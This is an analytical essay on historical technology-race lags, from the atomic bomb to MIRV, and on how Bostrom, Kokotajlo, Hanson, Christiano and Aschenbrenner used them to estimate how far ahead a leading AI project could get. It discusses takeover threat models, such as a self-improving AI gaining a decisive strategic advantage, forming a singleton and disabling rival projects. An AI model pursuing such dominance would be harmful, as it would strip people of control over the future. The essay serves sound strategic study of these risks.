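# Historical technology-race lags and the expected lead of an AI frontrunner

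## What Superintelligence said about how far ahead a leader would be

A technology race is a contest in which two or more states, firms or laboratories try to be first to develop the same technical capability. The lag (or the lead, from the winner's side) is the time between the first project to succeed and the next. Historians can measure it to within a few weeks for the atomic bomb or the first satellite, but nobody could know beforehand what it would be for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Early writers on the dangers of AI wanted a figure because much of what they feared depended on whether the leading project would be a little ahead of its rivals or out of their reach. So they looked at past races, above all the Cold War contests over nuclear weapons, missiles and space launch.

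The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, made the best-known estimate of how far ahead a leader would be. He asked whether the first project to approach a machine vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined could dictate the future to everyone else. He called that position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority, technological and otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. A project with this advantage could suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

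Bostrom's nearest historical example shows how high that bar is. The United States was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949, and he thought it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to build one, but it did not form a singleton. He judged that a war to keep the monopoly would have done almost unthinkable harm. Negotiation also failed when Stalin rejected the 1946 American plan to put nuclear technology under a United Nations agency. With a wide enough technological lead, a state could disarm every other state at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and would be much more tempted to do so. The outcome therefore depended not only on the length of the four-year lead over the Soviet Union but also on how much extra capability the United States could gain in that time.

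### Three speeds of takeoff

How far ahead a leader would be depends on how fast the technology is moving. Bostrom used "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. The takeoff begins at the "human baseline", when a machine matches the abilities of a representative adult in a developed country in 2014, with the usual aids such as books and computers. It ends at strong superintelligence, which is far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Along the way the system may pass the "crossover", the point after which it improves mainly through its own work rather than people's.

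A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, at most weeks. Nobody has time to deliberate, so the outcome depends on preparations already in place. A medium takeoff lasts months to a few years, so governments can respond through existing institutions but have little time to build new ones. A slow takeoff lasts many years or decades, long enough to negotiate treaties, train experts and correct mistakes.

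Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He reasoned from a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to grow, first because a promising project attracts money and researchers, and later because the system does more of the design work itself. He also thought recalcitrance could fall near the human level. The system might take only weeks to read a large part of what humanity has written, or its owners might rent a thousand times more computers. Neither is certain. Bostrom acknowledged that if the first human-level machine already needed an expensive supercomputer, nobody could multiply its hardware cheaply.

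*Superintelligence* gives a first answer by comparing the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts a week and the follower is a month behind, the frontrunner finishes before the follower starts. If the takeoff lasts thirty years and the follower is two years behind, both go through nearly all of it at the same time, probably alongside others, and no one has an overwhelming lead at any point. With a medium takeoff, the answer depends on the actual lag.

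### Imitation, headwinds and cyclists

Leads can shrink or grow during a race. Copying is usually easier than inventing, and Bostrom compared imitation to a headwind that disadvantages the leader and benefits those behind. Governments may also tax a runaway leader, expropriate it or break it up. But Bostrom argued that the headwind need not get stronger as the gap widens. A racing cyclist who drops too far behind another loses shelter from the wind. A follower in technology can likewise fall so far behind that it cannot use the leader's latest advances, because they work only on a platform it lacks. A sufficiently dominant leader might also be able to stop its leaks or sabotage its competitors.

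Bostrom added that an AI system might keep secrets better than a company can. Its parts would have no interests of their own, so a rival would have no disgruntled employee to poach or bribe. But he pointed out in an endnote that a "seed AI", the early system that does the self-improving, is software, which a thief could carry off on a portable memory device. These effects seem hard to weigh by reasoning alone, and Bostrom turned to history for a sense of plausible gaps.

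### Six races between the superpowers

Bostrom concluded that when a technology matters strategically, the second project usually succeeds "a few months to a few years" after the first. His evidence is a table in Box 5 of the book, which shows the years in which ten countries acquired six military and space technologies. For each technology he estimated, "very approximately", the gap between the leader and the nearest follower. In all six cases those two were the United States and the Soviet Union. The technologies include the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets.

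| Capability | First | Next | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human launch | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| ICBM | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| MIRV | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

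The six lags total 154 months, so the mean is about 26 months. The median, halfway between 4 and 36, is 20. Neither figure matches any race on the list, since three of the lags are four months or less and the other three are three years or more. A case drawn at random as a guide to AI would be equally likely to give a lead too short to do much with or one longer than most medium takeoffs. The sample is also effectively smaller than six, because the same two countries appear in every case and the three short lags all come from closely related rocket programmes.

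Bostrom placed these races at the end of a much longer history in which gaps narrowed as knowledge spread faster. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years and made it a capital crime to reveal the technique or export silkworms. According to a story that Bostrom doubted in an endnote, a Japanese expedition around AD 300 captured some silkworm eggs and four Chinese girls, whom it forced to reveal the craft. Byzantium began producing silk in 522. Chinese potters were making porcelain by about 600, but Europeans didn't master it until the eighteenth century.

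Five years, the lag in the slowest Cold War race, is short compared with the gaps of a thousand years or more for silk and porcelain, but those were not races in the same sense. The Romans paid a high price for silk cloth and never learnt how to make it, and no rival project was close behind the Chinese one. Nor do the lags shrink steadily within the modern set. In order of first achievement, they are 49, 36, 4, 4, 1 and 60 months, so the latest race has the longest lag.

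### How much weight the dates can bear

Bostrom warned in another endnote that a gap is often somewhat arbitrary because it depends on what counts as an equivalent capability. His table has two examples. He dated the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, the year of the first Soviet test with any fusion reactions, but noted that the first "true" fusion bomb, with most of its power from fusion, came in 1955. His 36-month lag fits only the later date, since the United States tested its bomb in 1952. For ICBMs, he counted from the deployment of a system with a range above 5,000 kilometres; counting from the first successful test flight would have put the Soviet Union ahead. He gave no lag for radar. At least two countries were using it within a couple of years of its introduction, but exact figures in months were hard to find.

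Followers in many of these races also had help from espionage and published information. Seeing that something can work encourages others to try, as does the fear of falling behind. The 49 months for the fission bomb therefore measure how long a second country took when it could see that the first had succeeded. Nobody knows how long it would have taken alone. The lag with such help may well be the right measure for AI, since followers would be watching the leader there too, but the precedents apply only if AI projects leak about as much as the weapons programmes did.

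Bostrom thought there were closer comparisons to AI than bombs and rockets. Mathematical inventions are perhaps more like AI because they need no new physical infrastructure. He mentioned public-key cryptography, which British government cryptographers knew about some years before academics published it. Large software projects might be a closer analogy still, but he could give no precise lags for them because developers usually release software in instalments and competing systems rarely do quite the same things. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) listed the size of the gaps between modern software projects as a question for somebody to investigate.

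Bostrom thought that globalization and better surveillance might shorten typical lags, but he expected some minimum lag to remain. Some project will have better staff or better luck, and a rival that has backed the weaker of two approaches may need many months to switch, even if it can monitor the leader closely. Larks, a member of Katja Grace's group, did not see why, since a government with access to the leader's code could surely run it. Another reader answered that it may take a while to accept that one's own approach has lost, and that the code may not suit one's own computers. Those sound like delays of weeks or months, which are closer to the lags in the rocket races than to those in the bomb races.

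### A six-month lead in a one-year takeoff

Bostrom then compared the lags with the lengths of possible takeoffs and concluded that two projects were highly unlikely to be close enough together to go through a fast takeoff at the same time. He thought a medium takeoff could easily go either way, and that in a slow one several projects would very probably go through in parallel. One can check this against the six cases. Every lag is longer than a takeoff of two or three weeks and shorter than one of ten years. With a takeoff of one year, three of the followers would have started before the leader finished and three would not.

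But two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and one can still finish far ahead of the other. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts one year and the frontrunner is six months ahead. The frontrunner reaches the human baseline at month 0, the crossover, where self-improvement takes over, at month 9, and strong superintelligence at month 12. The follower reaches the human baseline at month 6 and is due at the crossover at month 15, so when the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover and depends mostly on human engineers. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to make it permanent by disabling the competing projects. He returned to his analogy of two cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the first passes the top and accelerates down the far side.

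A growth model in the preceding chapter of the book makes it possible to put rough numbers on that. Let I be the system's intelligence, and suppose that recalcitrance falls as 1/I while people outside the system supply a constant effort c. Then

dI/dt = cI

and Bostrom chose c so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort, which he set equal to I, has grown to match c. From there on

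dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within about 18 months. At 18 months the curve goes to infinity, though physical limits would intervene before that. Bostrom ran only one project through these equations, but suppose a second follows the same curve and stays six months behind. The frontrunner is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover, about 2.3 times as capable a year later, and about 260 times as capable when it has grown a thousandfold.

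All of this assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader's progress. Katja Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader objection in a 2014 review on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In his view, intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which requires thousands of good software modules, so there is no one place to improve it. A project that hides its innovations also gives up the income from selling them. And if better software speeds up innovation nearly as much outside the project as inside, the feedback gives the project little advantage.

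Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissent to Katja Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. One commenter objected that a project could dominate with less, by overpowering the world's armies or by theft, without ever producing most of the world's output. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the project smaller than those armies, and that states were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than to let the firm plunder theirs. He did agree with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. The disagreement was about how fast capability would improve, and hardly at all about the lags. That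 focus seems right, because the value of a six-month lead depends on how much happens in six months.

### What the range was a claim about

Hanson's summary described the lags in a way that Bostrom had not, likening the delays between AI projects to the "years and decades" between the dates when different nations could build nuclear weapons or rockets. The full table naturally gives that impression, since its dates for the fission bomb run from 1945 for the United States to 2006 for North Korea. But a frontrunner has to worry about its nearest follower, and Bostrom's gaps between first and second ranged from one month to five years.

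In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom held that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically significant projects. He used that range to judge how closely one project nearing superintelligence might follow another. He gave no figure for the gap between competing companies' commercial AI models. His worked example used a six-month lead, which is less than a third of the median lag in his six cases.

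### A lead as room for caution

A long lead looks dangerous in the chapter on decisive advantage, but later in the book Bostrom gave a reason to want one. In his simple model of an AI race, each team divides its resources between speed and safety. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, and in equilibrium no team spends anything on safety. When capabilities differ more widely, skipping precautions is less likely to change who comes first, so teams have less reason to do it. A leader that knows it is ahead has some room to take extra precautions.

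Three years after the book, Bostrom put a number on that margin in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He supposed that designing, building and testing a way to control the system takes six months after everything else is ready. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. He expected that publishing code and methods openly would make the race closer, which would make such a pause harder but also make it less likely that a small group takes control of the future. By the lags in Box 5, a leader could have paused for six months and still finished first in both bomb races and the MIRV race, but not in any of the three rocket races.

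## How later writers turned past lags into expected AI leads

Bostrom's lags show how long followers took to catch up in earlier races, but not how long an AI lead would have to be to let the leader take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to work that out from industrial history. He was answering an argument he had often heard from people who expected a "soft" takeoff, with continuous growth across many projects. They thought nobody could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff because several rivals would always be close behind. They often cited Paul Christiano, who had said that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo assumed this was true and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the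 world, whether or not it chose to.

### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo started by comparing military power across time. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He imagined giving countries similar ratings, and estimated that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest country was at least 400 points above the whole world of thirty years earlier. Germany in 1939, for instance, could probably have beaten everyone in 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter plane could beat planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian, and the ratings are guesses. They seem reasonable for ships and aircraft, but less reasonable for occupying a continent.

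A thirty-year lead would therefore have been decisive in the industrial era, if anyone had gained one. If AI makes progress 10 times as fast, thirty years of progress would take three years. At 100 times the speed, it would take 0.3 years, or just under four months. Kokotajlo thought leads of this size were fairly common in technology. Box 5 partly supports him, since only the lag for human spaceflight is shorter than 0.3 years.

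Explaining how a project could keep such a lead was harder. Kokotajlo's critics said that the leading project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Each project can use everything public plus its own secrets. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even though the others together discover far more. If it also makes discoveries slightly faster than the runner-up, its stock of secrets also grows faster.

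Secrets get out through leaks, spies and products that competitors can copy. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up 10- or 100-fold along with the technology, because the people and institutions would be much the same as now. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make a bomb. That example may favour his argument too much because, as Larks had observed in Katja Grace's reading group, a country that leaves a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and acquire fissile material, whereas stolen software might be enough for an AI project. Kokotajlo also noted that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. He thought an AI project could keep its secrets better, since an entire economy leaks far more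 than one project.

Kokotajlo answered Hanson's earlier objection about lost sales by saying that investors or a parent company could cover a secretive project's losses for about five years, much as DeepMind's parent company was then absorbing losses of roughly a billion dollars a year. Christiano replied in the comments that companies let others use their inventions because the payments fund more inventions, so a project that refused the money would fall behind in computing power. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that a company could avoid this by selling the use of a system without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

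In Kokotajlo's closing scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" and the first is a year ahead of the second. He thought such a gap was normal for technology projects but gave no examples. Spying, leaks and sales then cut the lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That would require progress 30 to 300 times as fast. At his starting figure of 10 to 100 times, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

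### Two cars on a motorway ramp

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead. An idea lead is the number of discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks, while a clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current total.

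If all projects keep all their discoveries secret and each makes progress in proportion to what it already knows, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compared such projects to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up a motorway ramp. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead on the motorway. Suppose each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, and the leader has 800 ideas and the follower 100. The follower needs three doublings to reach 800, so it is three years behind. A year later the totals are 1,600 and 200. The lead in ideas has doubled from 700 to 1,400, but the follower is still three years behind. The time lead also stays constant if two projects follow Bostrom's growth curve six months apart and neither learns from the other.

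A leader might make only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and get the other 90% from public research. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind that supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes just as hard on the car behind. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

In a hypothetical example, each project gains 100 ideas a year, 90 from public research and 10 of its own, and the leader is 300 ideas ahead. All research then speeds up, but the lead stays at 300 ideas. Kokotajlo assumes that a decisive advantage would require a lead equal to thirty years of progress at the original pace, which in this example is 3,000 ideas.

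| Pace of research | New ideas per project per year | Clock-time lead from 300 ideas | Clock-time lead from 3,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times | 1,000 | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 11 days | 3.6 months |

The lead a project needs gets shorter as research speeds up, as Kokotajlo had said in 2019, but its actual lead shrinks just as fast and stays at a tenth of what it needs. The leader's in-house research may go somewhat better than its follower's, since it has more ideas to build on. If a year at ten times the original pace increases its margin from 300 ideas to 330, the follower can still make that up in four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would have to increase its margin tenfold. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth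 century.

The correction also undermines the comparison with Box 5. The lags of three to five years arose at the ordinary pace of twentieth-century research. At ten times that pace, the same lags would last about four to six months if most of the progress were public.

Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument but kept some of its steps. He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive and that such leads were common, though he had not investigated either point in detail. But he no longer expected a leader to keep such a lead easily. He listed some things that might help: a known leader attracts talent and investment, more users bring more data, and big companies can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. He also guessed that a company with 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.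 On the figures above, if rivals kept nothing secret, such a company would need nine years to build a margin of 3,000 ideas at ten times the original pace, but less than one year at 100 times. So his guess looks reasonable mainly at the fast end of his range.

One commenter suggested that spying and leaks might speed up less than research does, which would let a leader hoard more ideas before they got out. Kokotajlo agreed, but did not know whether this would fully offset the automatic shrinkage of the lead.

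### Smaller prizes for the first mover

Robin Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* (2008) had argued for small leads from a much longer history. It divided the past into periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Hanson then asked how much the first group to enter each period had gained over everyone else. Early humans passed through bottlenecks in which at most a few thousand people became the ancestors of everyone now alive. Invading farmers contributed only about 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali, because the locals learnt the farmers' techniques fast enough to survive. Western Europe, the first region to industrialize, had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson estimated that its share of descendants had grown by a factor of less than 2.5.

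The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson gave three reasons for the decline. Fewer generations now pass in each doubling of the economy, so family lines have less time to diverge. People can copy an insight rather than be displaced by those who had it first. Regions also depend on one another more. Britain, for example, started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

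For the first of these reasons, Hanson supposed that a head start might last a fixed fraction of the time the economy takes to double. Kokotajlo missed a very similar point in 2019. A head start of half the doubling time would last more than seven years in an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but only about two weeks in one that doubles every month. Hanson expected the next doubling time to be between a week and a month.

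Hanson and Kokotajlo drew opposite lessons from the Industrial Revolution partly because they measured gains differently. Hanson counted descendants, though he acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in economic output. Kokotajlo looked at who could have conquered whom, and noted that a handful of advanced countries had divided most of the world among themselves. Power seems the better measure for a decisive strategic advantage. Even by that measure, however, several countries shared the gains and kept one another in check.

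That autumn, Hanson continued the argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who thought that a single AI might improve itself very quickly. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), Hanson listed conditions that put the best competitor far ahead of the others, such as unequal resources or a design that depends on a few crucial choices. He wrote that leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, and that adding competitors puts the winner closer to the runner-up but further above the average.

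Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to help it build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights were not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

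Yudkowsky thought the comparison overlooked the new possibility that an AI could redesign its own intelligence, since Engelbart's tools had left the human brain unchanged. The only event he could think of that was comparable in scale was the appearance of the first molecule that copied itself. He also objected that putting farming, industry and self-improving AI in one reference class nearly assumed the conclusion. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was more than 10%.

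Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in 2011 to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists had. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson wrote that the key issue was how many powerful insights into the architecture of thinking remained undiscovered. He thought such insights were rare. If he was right, followers could acquire most of a leader's advantages piece by piece.

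Christiano reached a similar expectation from the ordinary economics of technology. In his contribution to Katja Grace's 2014 post, he wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. A small group normally sells or leases what it has invented, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. In a comment he added that, without rapid changes, he saw little reason to expect AI to be an exception. He allowed that a sudden change in what resources are worth could produce one: if AI research capacity quickly became most of what mattered, a company might go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. He later told Kokotajlo that a major world power, unlike a company, could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war.

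### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, returned to military comparisons in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected countries with superintelligence to dominate those without it to a degree not seen since the arrival of nuclear weapons. But his main illustration of the advantage a lead gives was the 1991 Gulf War, where he estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more.

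Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the much longer lead in the Gulf War. That is close to Kokotajlo's calculation at the slow end of his range. Aschenbrenner thought a few months might be enough in a very rapid intelligence explosion. The Gulf War shows how much a long lead matters, but it gives no reason to expect that one AI project will get one.

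He did not derive his figures from past lags either. He wanted the democracies to have a "healthy lead" of, say, two years, so that they could give up perhaps six months of it to make their systems safe. He thought a two-month lead would leave them no margin. He expected Western laboratories to be well ahead by default, but thought China could steal the key algorithms unless the laboratories improved their security very soon.

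Of these writers, only Kokotajlo inferred the length of an AI lead from what he took to be the usual gap between technology projects, and he guessed one year. Aschenbrenner's two years was a goal. Hanson estimated shares of descendants and growth rates, and Christiano estimated a necessary gain in productivity, but neither estimated how many months would separate the first AI project from the second. None of the four examined the individual Cold War races to find out why some followers needed years and others only weeks.

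## The atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

The first lag in Bostrom's table is 49 months. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. These bombs get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. They need either enriched uranium or plutonium. Factories make enriched uranium by concentrating a form that accounts for less than 1% of the natural metal, and reactors make plutonium from ordinary uranium. Both methods require large amounts of ore and huge industrial plants.

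### Orders in the same month

Physicists in several countries began thinking about a bomb soon after news of fission came out in January 1939. In the Soviet Union, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich were working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction when the German invasion of June 1941 stopped nearly all such research, according to the historian David Holloway (Nuclear Museum, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). The American programme was slow at first too. It spent only $15 million in its first three years, under a badly run committee, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

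The MAUD report, written by British scientists in July 1941, concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready within a few years. By October President Roosevelt had seen the case for a bomb and told his scientific advisers to go ahead. A summary also reached Moscow that autumn through John Cairncross, a British official who spied for the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government did nothing with it. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, and the German army was advancing on Moscow.

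In September 1942, the United States put General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. Over the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb as in the previous three, and the project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. On 28 September 1942, Stalin ordered a project to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Its director, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. As late as May 1945, he and Beria were asking for only another 400 people.

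On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin turned this research project into a crash programme. He set up a special committee to direct it and a management body for the new plants, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some capacity, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported that two RAND Corporation researchers, mostly by reading Soviet scientific periodicals, had found that Soviet work had begun before the war ended, and not after it as many Americans had thought.

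### A programme without uranium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium ore. It knew of some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not produce much. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes the agency through which Groves tried to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium by controlling the world market. Ord estimates that the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, while the historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, puts their share of all known uranium at 97%.

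The Soviet Union therefore took what uranium it could find in Germany. American troops had already removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area due to become part of the Soviet zone, but Khariton found another 100 tons in a small town. Kurchatov reckoned that this saved him a year in building his first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, in their zone of Germany. About half of the 600,000 people in the 1951 figures were prospecting for uranium or mining it. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, writes that Soviet ore often contained as little as 1% to 2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the best ore under American control.

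The industrial plant caused further delays. Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, but even the experimental reactor was not running until December 1946. His engineers then had to shut down their first production reactor for a year, and they made no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Beria had to write to Stalin that the project would miss its dates. The bomb was about two years late by the Soviet schedule, although it seemed very early to Americans.

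Stalin could make up some of the time in ways Groves could not. He used prisoners as labourers, carried off heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe, and let an impoverished population go without. Gordin thinks most forecasters left this out.

### What the spies saved

Soviet agents supplied about 10,000 pages on the Western bomb projects. In 1943 Kurchatov learned from their reports that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb, neither of which his own scientists had realised. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, later passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied that design for their first test because they were under pressure to work quickly. Historians are still identifying spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask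 Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reported that they had identified Oscar Seborer, an engineer who had worked at Los Alamos.

The Soviets also learnt something from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the US government released on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wanted a clear line between what scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. The report covered the separation of uranium and the production of plutonium but left out the most sensitive details. Ord thinks it would have helped most countries a great deal but gave the Soviets little beyond confirmation of reports that they had only half trusted. The one exception was a sentence in the first printing about a reactor problem that the censors had meant to keep secret. They cut it from the second printing, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions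 sentence by sentence noticed the omission.

Perhaps the most useful fact for a rival was that a bomb could work at all. Before Hiroshima proved it, a government risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. Many American scientists argued in the late 1940s that this had been the only real secret and that it was now out. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), Groves and other well-informed generals thought a rival would need a long time to rediscover all the industrial know-how, and they wanted secrecy only to make the job slower and more expensive.

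Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate. Richard Rhodes, whose histories of the bomb are among Ord's main sources, says two, mostly because the Soviets heard about plutonium in March 1943 rather than August 1945. That seems a little high, since Kurchatov had very few people and hardly any uranium for most of those 29 months. But Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* points to a similar or larger figure. According to Carnegie Quarterly's summary of it, *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which would have made the lag roughly 65 to 90 months.

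The highest estimate comes from David Burke's biography of Melita Norwood, a British woman who passed technical papers to Moscow. Burke says she sped up the Soviet bomb by five years. History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme*, which reports the claim, calls the book "controversial". The claim is hard to reconcile with Holloway's dates, by which all the spies together saved no more than about three years.

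Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviets. Soviet scientists did not fully trust the stolen information and repeated the work. Most of the effort in building a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviets had to work out most of that on their own.

In Russia, credit for the Soviet bomb became a matter of national pride. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, described a bitter dispute in the 1990s over whether the scientists or the intelligence services deserved it. Kurchatov had not been free to tell his colleagues that his best ideas came from intelligence, and many of them had admired his intuition.

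### What American officials expected

Groves knew more about the Manhattan Project than anyone, but his forecasts were among the worst. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviets would need 3 years for the science and 5 years of major effort for the industrial problems, or 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20, if they worked in complete secrecy. The table compares some of the forecasts with the first Soviet test in August 1949.

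| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Late 1947 | 20 months too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 | 2 years too late |
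| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years too late |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | More than 2 years too late |
| CIA | July 1948, repeated August 1949 | Mid-1953 most likely | Nearly 4 years too late |

Gordin noticed that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly, which most outsiders did not, and as an engineer he took the industrial problems seriously. He was right that these would slow the Soviets more than the physics would. The physicists came closer partly because they gave less weight to obstacles that Stalin could force his way through. Groves also knew more than other forecasters about Soviet spying, but he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

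The popular estimate of five years was also ambiguous. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1948, and some meant a first test while others may have meant a working reactor or a usable stockpile. Military interests also influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared that nuclear weapons would make it obsolete, preferred to think one was a long way off.

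The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate. The first, in 1946, was 1950 to 1953. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. Burr found in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that they gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the Soviet explosion. By then, Burr writes, the director of the CIA had already given Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific, with an atomic explosion in Asia as its first hypothesis. The Soviet government had not announced the test, which might have remained secret without the new American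 detection system.

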